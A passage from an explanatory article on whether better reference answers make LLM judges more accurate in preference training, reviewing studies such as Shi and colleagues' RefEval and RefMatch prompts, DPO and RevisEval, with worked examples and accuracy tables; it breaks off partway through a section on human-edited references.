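# Do better reference answers improve preference training? Reference quality and the reliability of AI judges

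## What is a reference answer, and how does it enter preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same instruction, have the better one in each pair marked, and adjust the model so that answers like it become more probable. Each marked pair is called a preference pair. People can do the marking, but they are slow and expensive, so other language models now do much of it. A model used this way is called a judge, and it either scores a single answer or picks the better of two.

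A reference answer, or reference, is an example of a good response that developers include in the judge's prompt. It answers the same instruction as the responses being judged. Judging is called reference-guided when the prompt includes a reference and reference-free when it doesn't. The reference can come from a stronger model, the judge itself, a human writer, or a person who corrected a machine's draft. These sources differ a lot in price, so it matters whether a better reference makes the judge more accurate and whether that improves the trained model.

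### Why open-ended tasks lack an automatic check

In mathematics, developers can often train a model without a judge, because a short program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution and reward a match. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence or for advice to a patient with headaches. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives medical consultation and scientific question answering as typical tasks where no standard answer exists, quality is partly subjective, and human experts usually evaluate the answers.

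For such tasks, developers have mostly trained on preferences from humans or from an AI judge, and the judge has usually worked without a reference answer. A maths checker, by contrast, always has a gold solution to compare against. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a judge with a reference could act as a "soft verifier" where no exact checker exists. They also argue that good answers may be available even when preference labels are expensive. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) starts from the same situation, but trains a judge to estimate how likely an answer is to come from the reference collection and uses that estimate as the only reward.

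A reference allows only a partial check because it is one good answer among many, whereas a maths solution settles what counts as right. A candidate that contradicts a sound reference on a fact is probably wrong, but one that differs only in wording, order or emphasis may be just as good or better. Comparison methods that need little computation are bad at deciding which differences matter, or don't do it at all. BLEU and ROUGE, two old measures from machine translation and summarisation, count the words and word sequences that two texts share. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares several ways of turning a reference into a reward, including plain BLEU overlap, the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference, and separate checks on content and style. With a reference-based judge, a language model reads all the texts together and decides which differences matter,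 which is more flexible but harder to audit.

### What makes a reference good

An instruction might ask for an explanation, in at most three sentences, of why the sea is salty, written for a ten-year-old. A decent reference answer might explain that rain washes a little salt out of rocks, rivers carry it to the sea, the sun turns sea water into vapour but leaves the salt behind, and the salt has built up over millions of years.

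Reference quality includes correctness, completeness and fit to the instruction. In the example, a reference that said the salt comes from fish would be incorrect. One that mentioned rivers but not evaporation would be true but incomplete, because it wouldn't explain why rivers aren't salty too. To fit the instruction, the answer must be at most three sentences long and use words a ten-year-old knows. When Shi and colleagues describe how an expert on their team edited references by hand, they list the aims as correctness, completeness and precise adherence to every requirement.

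Style is the remaining part of reference quality, and it is harder to rank than correctness. A more correct reference is always better, but a paragraph is often no better or worse than a list, and a chatty tone no better or worse than a dry one. A judge that compares candidates with a reference may still favour the candidate that looks like it. A reference can also be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, a strong model may write one that is accurate and thorough but runs to four paragraphs when the answer should take three sentences. When experimenters change the writer of the references, such as from a weak model to a strong one, they change all of these parts together, so they can't tell from a difference in outcome which part was responsible.

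### What makes a judge reliable

Judge accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the answer that human annotators preferred. The human label is treated as correct by convention, but annotators sometimes disagree with each other, and how often they do depends on the material. Among the test sets that Shi and colleagues use, annotators agreed on 81% of expert-labelled pairs from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and on 95% of pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer is designed to be superficially appealing.

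Raw accuracy flatters a judge, because a coin flip between two answers already gets half of them right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between judge and humans, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each picks each option. If both pick the first answer half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports accuracy and kappa for 21 judges. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark objective correctness, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) matched 66.7% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.31.

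A reliable judge should also prefer the same answer when the two answers swap places. The position flip rate is the fraction of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. Repeating the question in the same order does not detect this problem, since a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs was above 0.95, yet the share of wins for the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. The deviation was smaller for newer and larger judges but varied between them, at 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, both from early 2026.

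Repeatability is still worth measuring. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave each of 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict. The study is small and deliberately used close answer pairs. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so position effects may explain some of the differing verdicts.

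The third part is agreement between judges, meaning how often two different models pick the same answer. High agreement is reassuring only if the judges' errors are independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that taking a majority vote among a group of judges added little, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A shared reference gives every judge the same information, so agreement can rise either because that information is right or because the judges have all followed the same error.

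Shi and colleagues run each test comparison twice, once in each order, and average the two accuracies. This keeps a judge's habit of favoring one position from systematically raising or lowering its score. It also hides the habit, because a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%.

None of these measures guarantees a better trained model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, then trained small models on the verdicts. When the judge GPT-OSS-20B gave marks from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Yet the models trained on those marks scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because finer marks separate answers that true-or-false verdicts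 leave tied, and a model learns nothing from a tie. References, like anything else that changes a judge, should therefore be tested separately for their effect on the judge's accuracy and on the trained model.

### From 60,000 instructions to preference pairs

Shi and colleagues took 60,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied requests. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, wrote one reference answer for each, which cost about US$40 in total. The researchers then put two much smaller models through the training. Meta had already tuned the first, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as an assistant. The researchers gave the second, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a basic tuning on a public set of instructions and answers beforehand.

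Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the references. Given an instruction, it raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of the reference. For the question about the sea, this trains the model to reproduce DeepSeek-V3's explanation nearly word for word. The model goes through the references twice.

Next, the model writes five answers of its own to each instruction, with the randomness set high enough (a temperature of 0.8) for the five to differ. Researchers call such data on-policy, because the answers come from the model in training and not from some other system. Earlier studies had found that pairs made this way train better than ready-made ones. Suppose the five answers about the sea are these:

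- A covers the rivers and the evaporation, in three simple sentences.
- B does the same, also in three sentences, and adds that hot springs on the sea floor release minerals too, which is true.
- C is correct but runs to six sentences and uses the word "precipitation".
- D claims that the salt comes from fish.
- E mentions the rivers and stops there.

The judge is the model itself, as it stands after the imitation stage. For each instruction, it compares all ten possible pairs of the five answers, with the reference in view. Each answer's score is the average of its verdicts. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair, and the other three are discarded. Over 60,000 instructions, this comes to 600,000 judgments, or one per pair, so the training procedure, unlike the accuracy tests, apparently does not repeat each comparison with the answers swapped. But each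 answer takes part in four comparisons, so a single wrong verdict will often not change which answers rank highest and lowest.

Shi and colleagues call the procedure self-improvement because no outside judge labels the pairs. They sometimes call it "semi-self-improvement", which is more accurate because every reference comes from a far stronger model.

### Two ways of telling the judge what the reference is for

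Earlier reference-guided prompts mostly added the reference to a general list of criteria and left the judge to decide how to use it. Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts that give the judge more guidance.

RefEval uses the reference as a benchmark. The judge still decides which output follows the instruction better, and most of the prompt is the same as in the researchers' reference-free version. In both, the judge should check that each output follows the instruction precisely, is factually accurate, and is brief unless the instruction asks for an explanation. The judge should also ignore the order of the outputs. RefEval adds three uses for the reference. The judge should check facts against it, work out how it succeeds and compare how closely each output comes to that, and mark down extraneous content that "goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output".

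RefMatch goes further and makes the reference the target: "Your goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." To keep the judge from just counting shared words, the researchers added that shared words or formatting don't count as a match if the output fails the instruction, and that the judge should first identify which aspects of the reference are essential. They also kept the rule against content beyond the reference. Under both prompts, the judge must give only its choice between the two outputs, with no reasoning.

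The difference between RefEval and RefMatch matters most when a candidate is good in a way that the reference isn't. Under RefEval, a judge can in principle prefer such a candidate because the test is still whether it follows the instruction, while under RefMatch the judge has much less room to do so. Answer B about the sea is awkward for both methods. Its remark about hot springs is true and arguably makes the explanation more complete, but the reference doesn't mention them, so the rule against extra content counts against B. A reference-free judge might well have put B first. How much the rule matters in practice depends on the judge, but it makes the completeness of the reference more important, because a candidate may lose marks for including anything the reference leaves out.

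Both prompts also present the reference as correct, whatever it contains. RefEval describes it as "effective and factually correct" and RefMatch as "ground-truth". Shi and colleagues used RefEval for the training run.

Suppose the RefEval judge gives A four wins out of four, B three, E two, C one and D none. The preference pair for this instruction is then A over D.

### What DPO does with a pair

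The last step is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Older methods first train a separate reward model to predict preferences and then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly, by making this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

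- $x$ is the instruction, $y_w$ the preferred answer (here A) and $y_l$ the other one (here D).
- $D$ is the set of all preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $p_0$ is the same probability under the starting model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. Papers write $p_{\text{ref}}$ and call this copy the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference answers.
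- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Shi and colleagues tried values between 0.005 and 0.1.

The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences: each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The second is that training should maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues use the known solution of that second problem, in which the best model multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Solving for the reward gives

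$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling term. It depends only on the instruction, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the expression inside the loss. A model's own probabilities, set against those of its starting copy, thus do the job of a reward model.

At the first step of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, later in training, the model gives answer A twice its original probability and answer D half. The expression is now $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, or about 0.139, and the loss has fallen to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the updates are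 largest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. This weighting is sensible when the judge's verdicts are right, but when the judge has picked the worse answer, a model that correctly ranks that answer lower gets a larger update towards it.

The loss includes no information about how the judge reached its verdict, such as the reference, the judge's prompt, or the margin by which A won.

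### The same text enters twice

This pipeline uses each reference twice. During imitation, every word of the reference is a training target. During judging, the reference serves as a guide and can influence which of the model's own five answers are chosen as best and worst. Those two answers form the training pair, so none of the reference's words become targets at this stage. There are twenty ways to choose a best and a worst from five answers, so for each instruction the reference only influences which of twenty outcomes is chosen. That is far less information than a full text to copy, but it concerns answers the model tends to give.

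The two jobs also interact, because the imitation stage uses the references to produce both the judge and the writer of the five answers. The starting model $p_0$, against which DPO measures changes, has also been through imitation. Shi and colleagues include a comparison run with a reference-free judge, but this removes the reference only from the judging step. Rerunning the whole pipeline with references from a better writer changes the text to copy, the judge and the judge's guide all at once, so it is hard to credit a gain in the final scores to better judging.

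## Does a judge need a better reference, or just a reference?

Shi and colleagues tested their judging prompts before training any models. They had each of eleven open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, choose between two answers in 1,385 human-labelled comparisons. GPT-4o, which they treat as stronger than all eleven, wrote the references.

The comparisons come from five datasets: 319 from LLMBar-Adversarial, 200 from MT-Bench, 100 from LLMBar-Natural (ordinary instructions), 411 from InstruSum (summarising documents to detailed specifications) and 355 from *HREF* (2024). *HREF* pairs instructions with human-written answers, but the judges saw GPT-4o's references here too. The researchers left out HREF's brainstorming and open-question items, partly because preferences about them are more subjective. The test therefore leans towards instructions where one answer is clearly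 better, and a reference may help less on the open-ended requests that motivated the work.

With the researchers' own reference-free prompt, the judges were right 73.7% of the time on average. With GPT-4o's references and the RefEval prompt, they were right 79.1% of the time, a gain of 5.4 points. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.4 points either way and don't overlap. The paper's headline gain is 6.8 points, but it compares RefEval with an older reference-free prompt that scored 72.3%, so 5.4 is the fairer figure. Judges that scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 also improved, from 67.8% to 73.6%, but in that comparison the wording of the prompt changed along with the reference.

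### Weaker judges gain more

The average hides a wide spread. These are six of the eleven judges, with accuracy in per cent:

| Judge | Older reference-free prompt | Newer reference-free prompt | RefEval with GPT-4o references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
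| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |

The four judges that started below 73% on the newer reference-free prompt gained between 5.2 and 9.5 points. Of the three that started above 83%, two gained 1.2 and 0.3 points and one lost 0.9. Starting accuracy seems to predict the gain better than model size does, since the model that gained the most has 12 billion parameters and is not among the smallest. The two Gemma models fit this pattern less well, as both started at about 80% and still gained almost five points.

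Shi and colleagues write that the improvement is statistically significant for every judge, but in their figures Qwen-2.5-14B got worse and Llama-3.1-70B's gain is too small to distinguish from noise. The per-judge figures also average 75.8% without references and 80.0% with them, which would make the overall gain 4.2 points instead of 5.4.

Some of the most striking individual gains come mostly from a newer prompt rather than from references. The paper credits RefEval with improving Llama-3-8B by about 17 points over the older prompt. The newer prompt without a reference accounts for 12.2 of those points, and the reference adds 5.2.

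It isn't surprising that weak judges benefit more, since they have more mistakes to correct. The best models of 2026 are much stronger than any of these eleven, so if the pattern holds, a reference from GPT-4o probably wouldn't help them much.

### Why the judges agree more

References also raised the average agreement between pairs of the eleven judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Agreement rose most on HREF (7.7 points) and MT-Bench (7.1), and least on LLMBar-Adversarial (2.0). Shi and colleagues suggest that references give the judges a shared grounding and so reduce the variation in their decisions.

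That may be true, but the judges would have agreed more anyway. There are only two answers to choose from, so two judges that are both right must have picked the same one. If each is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

which is about 61% for an accuracy of 73.7% and about 67% for 79.1%. This rough calculation treats all eleven judges as equally accurate. It predicts a rise of nearly six points from accuracy alone, and the observed rise was 4.8. The agreement figures therefore add little evidence beyond the accuracy figures.

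Agreement between the judges is about 15 points higher than it would be if their errors were independent, both with and without references. The judges evidently tend to fail on the same comparisons, and a shared reference did not change that much.

### The writer of the reference and the wording of the prompt

Switching from the reference-free prompt to RefEval gives the judge both a reference and instructions for using it. Testing whether the quality of the reference matters requires keeping the prompt's wording fixed and changing only who writes the reference. Shi and colleagues report one such comparison across all eleven judges, using an older prompt from the LLMBar benchmark that describes the reference only as the work of "a strong AI assistant."

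Average accuracy under this prompt was 73.3% when each judge wrote its own reference and 74.0% when GPT-4o wrote the references. The 0.7-point difference is well inside the margin of error of either figure. Compared with using their own references, accuracy with GPT-4o's was 0.9 points higher for the judges with at most 9 billion parameters and 0.3 points lower for the two largest judges.

Wording made a much bigger difference. With the same GPT-4o references, accuracy was 74.0% under the LLMBar prompt and 79.1% under RefEval. Part of this gap comes from general instructions that have nothing to do with the reference, such as the demand for brevity. Three prompts exist in versions with and without a reference, which gives a rough way to take that part out:

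| Prompt | No reference | GPT-4o reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% | 1.7 |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% | 5.4 |

So the same references were worth about three times as much under RefEval as under the LLMBar prompt.

It's hard to tell which part of RefEval's wording causes this. The extra guidance on using the reference could be the cause, and its absence would explain the small gain under the LLMBar prompt. But the HREF prompt already requires the judge to compare each answer with the reference for accuracy, naturalness and compliance with the instruction. RefEval-Rules, a variant that asks which answer achieves "similar effectiveness" to the reference, reached only 75.2%.

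The rule against extra content does line up with the scores. RefEval and the runner-up, RefMatch (77.7%), both include it. The other single-reference prompts lack it, and none of them scored above 76.2% with GPT-4o's references. The rule may explain much of RefEval's advantage by getting judges to mark down padding, but this is only a guess. The prompts differ in several other ways, and nobody has reported a run with just that rule removed.

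The gains also depend on the dataset. On LLMBar-Adversarial, references added 4.6 points with the LLMBar prompt and 8.3 with the HREF prompt. With either prompt, they added at most half a point on MT-Bench and InstruSum. RefEval gained 5.8 points on MT-Bench, but a different prompt could have delivered nearly all of that gain without a reference. The reference-free prompt RefEval is measured against scored unusually low there, at 70.9%, while HREF's reference-free prompt scored 76.5% on the same comparisons, almost the same as RefEval's 76.7%.

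There are two more reasons not to read too much into RefEval's lead. The researchers tried several prompts on these datasets and focused the paper on the ones that performed best, so the lead is probably somewhat inflated. The ranking also changes with the judge. When GPT-4o judged with its own answers as references, RefMatch lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 84.6%, while RefEval raised it slightly to 87.6%.

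Who writes the reference may still matter. Under the LLMBar prompt, the judges seem to have made little use of any reference, so a better one had little chance to help. A fairer test would give the eleven judges their own answers as references under RefEval, but the published results don't include this test.

The difference may be larger when judges rely more on the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that, for most models, skill at answering questions is only weakly related to skill at judging answers. The relation was stronger when models used their own answers as references, enough that the paper recommends choosing judges by how well they answer. When such a judge answers a question wrongly, it judges against a wrong reference.

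### How weak can the reference be?

Shi and colleagues also varied the strength of the writer under RefEval itself, though with only two judges. Besides GPT-4o, the references came from Mistral-Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, and Tulu-2-7B, an older and smaller model. The averages cover four of the five datasets, leaving out HREF:

| Writer of the reference | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen-2.5-7B as judge |
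|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

The answer seems to differ between the two columns. For the small Qwen judge, having any reference accounts for most of the gain. Tulu's references add 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4o's, and Nemo's do slightly worse than Tulu's although Nemo is the stronger model. For the large Llama judge, Tulu's references barely help and Nemo's provide most of the benefit. That would make sense if a reference helps mainly when it contains information the judge lacks, since a 7-billion-parameter model can provide little that a model ten times its size lacks.

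But these differences may be too small to support such a neat explanation. The researchers give no confidence intervals for this experiment, and their intervals for single judges on all five datasets extend about two points either way. Comparing two references on the same items is more precise, because the difficulty of the items cancels out. In the main experiment, a gain of 1.2 points for Qwen-2.5-72B was statistically significant. So Llama's 2.4-point gain from GPT-4o's references could well be real, and so could Qwen's gain from having a reference at all. Tulu's half-point lead over Nemo is less convincing, because if the four datasets count equally, changing the verdicts on two of the 100 LLMBar-Natural comparisons would produce it.

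Llama's column is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where GPT-4o's references raised the same judge's accuracy by only 0.3 points across all five datasets. If the datasets are weighted equally, an average gain of 2.4 points on four datasets and 0.3 on all five implies that the references lowered Llama's accuracy on the fifth, HREF, by about eight points. That seems unlikely, since the average accuracy of Llama and Qwen-2.5-72B rose slightly on HREF, from 86.4% to 87.8%, so the column is weak evidence whatever the cause of the discrepancy.

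An apparent slip elsewhere in the paper makes weak references look better than they are. In an appendix, Llama scores 83.4% with Tulu's references and 85.0% with Nemo's, against a reference-free baseline of 80.3%. That baseline matches Llama's score on LLMBar-Adversarial alone, while the correct one for the four datasets is 83.2%. Tulu's references therefore add 0.2 points, not the 3.1 implied by the wrong baseline.

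The experiment also measures a reference's strength only by which model wrote it. Nobody checked how many of Tulu's references were wrong, and on easy instructions a weak model's answer may be about as good as GPT-4o's. The choice of writer seems to matter less among strong models. The researchers replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in turn, and RefEval and RefMatch beat reference-free judging with each.

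A judge with no knowledge of its own depends entirely on the reference. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used the word-overlap measure BLEU to choose between chatbot answers and found that its choices agreed with people's significantly more often when the references came from strong models than from weaker ones. With five references for each instruction, BLEU matched human preferences 74.2% of the time, close to the 75.6% of a reward model with 27 billion parameters. BLEU can't recognize a poor reference, whereas a language model may notice the problem or ignore the reference. That may be partly why the differences among Shi and colleagues' references were small.

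### A reference made from the answer

So far the references have varied in who wrote them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RevisEval*, argue that a reference should also be relevant to the answers under judgment. An excellent reference may be no help if it takes a different approach from both candidates. Their method makes the reference out of one of the candidates:

$$r^* = \begin{cases} R(y_1 \mid y_2, x, a) & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ R(y_2 \mid y_1, x, a) & \text{with probability } 1/2 \end{cases}$$

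Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $a$ is the list of qualities to judge, and $R$ is a language model acting as reviser. $R$ rewrites one of the two answers, chosen at random. It also sees the other answer and can borrow from its strengths, but is warned that the other answer may not be any better. If the chosen answer is already good enough, $R$ should return it unchanged. A judge then compares both original answers with the revised text $r^*$, which the judge's prompt describes as reliable.

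The researchers tried two simpler schemes. When the reviser had to combine both answers on equal terms, it tended to force them into an incoherent text. When it revised each answer separately, each reference resembled only its source and favoured it.

The results include something that Shi and colleagues' study lacks, a comparison that varies the strength of the writer and the type of reference separately. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for judging, and the figures are average accuracies on MT-Bench, LLMBar and AlpacaFarm, a set of varied instructions with four human labels per comparison:

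| Writer of the reference | Direct answer to the instruction | Revision of a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4 | 68.8% | 70.4% |

Without a reference, the judge scored 59.9%. A direct answer from Llama itself raised this by 5.2 points, though part of that gain may come from training, because Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of the judge for use with and without references. Using GPT-4 instead of Llama to write the reference added another 3.7 points for direct answers and 4.5 for revisions. Revising instead of answering directly added only 0.8 points with Llama and 1.6 with GPT-4. On these figures, the strength of the model writing the reference matters more than the reference's relevance, though relevance may also matter.

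The effect of a stronger writer is also several times the 0.7 points that Shi and colleagues found under the LLMBar prompt, most likely because this judge was trained on about 9,800 examples of GPT-4 comparing answers with a reference and explaining its choice. A judge that has learned to use references can gain more from good ones and presumably lose more from bad ones.

When GPT-4 was both judge and reviser, its average accuracy was 74.9% without a reference, 76.4% with its own direct answers as references, and about 78% with its revisions. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because on all three datasets one revision followed by one verdict helped GPT-4 more than a majority vote over three reference-free verdicts.

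References also made the verdicts steadier. On MT-Bench, the tuned Llama judge changed its verdict on 49.1% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. This fell to 22.8% with a direct answer as the reference and 20.5% with a revised one. For GPT-4, the rates were 10.3% without a reference, 6.5% with a direct answer and 5.9% with a revised one. GPT-4 on AlpacaFarm was an exception. Its rate was close to 20% both without a reference and with a revised answer, and rose to 22.2% with a direct answer. Overall, most of the improvement in stability came from having any reference.

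### Does relevance matter as well as strength?

The best evidence that a reference's relevance matters comes from tasks with many good answers. On AlpacaFarm, using GPT-4's direct answers as references lowered its accuracy as a judge from 70.9% to 67.7%, while using revisions raised it to 72.9%. On LLMBar, where an instruction often has one correct response, direct answers did slightly better than revisions (79.9% against 79.0%).

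Story endings show the problem more clearly. GPT-4 scored machine-written endings, and Zhang and colleagues compared its ranking with human scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.24 without a reference, 0.18 with a human-written ending as the reference, and 0.25 with a revised version of the ending being judged. In one example, the story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. The human ending has him choke and eventually spit out the piece, while the machine-written ending has him drop some apples he brought from class. People gave the machine-written ending 3.8 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 3 when the reference was a tidied-up version of the same ending and 1 when the reference was the human ending, which had nothing wrong with it but told a different story.

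The researchers also present a more general argument, which is weaker. They sorted MT-Bench comparisons by how similar the reference was to the answers, using BERTScore, which relies on the language model BERT to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Reference-based accuracy rose with similarity, while reference-free accuracy stayed roughly level. But the reference-based method in this test simply picked the answer with the higher BERTScore. We would expect a similarity measure to work better when there is some similarity to measure, and a language model reading the same texts may not have the same limitation.

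*HREF* suggests the opposite for language-model judges. Every such judge agreed more with people when it used human-written references than when it used references from GPT-4 Turbo, even though machine-written texts resemble each other more in grammar and style. The machine-written references worked better for ROUGE and for a comparison based on the small language model RoBERTa. Surface resemblance seems to help simple measures most. A language model probably needs a reference that takes the same approach to the task, and BERTScore captures that only roughly.

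### When the revision keeps the error

A reference made by revising a candidate answer may keep the candidate's errors if the reviser doesn't notice them. Zhang and colleagues argue that models are better at producing good text than bad text, so good parts of an answer are more likely to survive revision than errors. They add that an error that does survive should do no harm. Suppose one answer has an error and two good passages, and the other has the same two passages and a third good one. If the reviser keeps everything, the reference shares three parts with each answer, and the judge is no worse off than without a reference.

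This holds only if the reviser picks up the missing passage from the other answer. In the earlier example about why the sea is salty, one answer credits rivers and evaporation and the other blames fish. If the draw selects the fish answer and the reviser sees nothing wrong with it, the prompt allows the reviser to return it unchanged. The judge then gets the fish answer as a reliable reference, and one of the candidates matches it word for word. If the draw selects the rivers answer, the reference favours that candidate in the same way. If the reviser changed nothing and the judge always followed the reference, accuracy would be 50%. Even in the researchers' balanced case, the reference presents a false statement as true.

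In one of the paper's own success stories, the reviser had in effect chosen the winner before the judge compared the answers. The instruction is to classify the words "happy" and "joyful". One answer is "Happy -> Emotions" and the other is "Emotions". The revised reference is identical to the second answer, and the judge correctly picks that answer, as people did.

The evidence that revisions are mostly correct also comes from a model. On average, GPT-4o rated the correctness of the original LLMBar answers at about 3.2 out of 5 and the revised references at 4.75. One revision correctly changed the conversion of 15°C from 77°F to 59°F. But no people rated the references, and GPT-4o might have missed the same errors that GPT-4 missed while revising.

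Results on harder material are mixed. On JudgeBench, revision raised GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy from 52.6% to 63.7%, but its accuracy on maths fell from 69.6% to 64.3%. GPT-4o improved on maths but fell slightly on coding, from 35.7% to 33.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o judged correctly 69.4% of the time without a reference and 70.9% with revisions. Using its own direct answers as references lowered its accuracy to 60.3%. Revision had an advantage on GPQA because every pair included an answer that GPT-4o had corrected using the official solution, so the reviser always had a correct answer to draw on. A model in training may produce two answers with the same mistake, and the reviser then has to find it without a correct answer to draw on.

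## What have human-edited references shown?

A model that revises references leaves in the errors it doesn't detect, but a knowledgeable person might catch them. Shi and colleagues tested on a small scale whether judges improve when given human-corrected references, which they called "Oracle" references. The experiment is their main evidence that good references help strong judges as well as weak ones.

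### Twenty-three corrected references

The test used LLMBar-Adversarial, the set of 319 comparisons in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. A model writing a reference can be misled in the same ways as a judge. In a simple example from the judging prompt in *HREF*, the instruction is to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?", but one candidate replies that the capital is Paris. A reference that also answered the question would be true but would favour the wrong candidate.

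The researchers randomly selected 23 comparisons from LLMBar-Adversarial that GPT-4o had judged incorrectly when using its own answers as references. One researcher, an expert in language processing, then revised those references. The researcher saw each instruction and GPT-4o's draft but not the candidate answers or the human label, and so couldn't tailor the reference to the winning candidate.

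Four judges took the test with the original and the edited references, under both of the researchers' prompts. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Judge | No reference | RefEval, GPT-4o's references | RefEval, edited | RefMatch, GPT-4o's references | RefMatch, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 71.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
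| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.3 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 83.9 |

All eight scores went up. Seven of the gains lie between 1.6 and 2.1 points, and Llama gained 4.0 points under RefMatch.

The percentages almost certainly cover all 319 comparisons, because the reference-free scores match those the paper gives for the full dataset, so one comparison is worth 0.31 points. A gain of 1.6 points is about 5 comparisons, and 4.0 points is about 13. Since the editor changed only 23 references, editing could add at most 23 comparisons, or 7.2 points.

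The other 296 references were therefore still as GPT-4o wrote them. Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that "human-written references" help stronger judges, but this phrase overstates the human contribution, since a person had corrected 7% of the texts.

GPT-4o gained about five comparisons after an expert corrected the references, so it still got roughly 18 of the 23 wrong. The number is a little uncertain because each comparison runs in both orders and GPT-4o may have erred in only one of them. Some of the original references may have been fine, and GPT-4o may have misjudged the candidates anyway. Some of the human labels may also be doubtful, and a better reference can't reliably fix a verdict on which people disagree. Annotators agreed on 95% of these pairs, so they disagreed on about 16. If GPT-4o went against the label on half of those, they would make up about a fifth of its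 errors, and about four of the 23.

### Choosing only the errors

Choosing comparisons that GPT-4o got wrong is a sensible way to find references that need repair, but it makes the gain hard to interpret. GPT-4o had got all 23 comparisons wrong, so its score on them could not fall.

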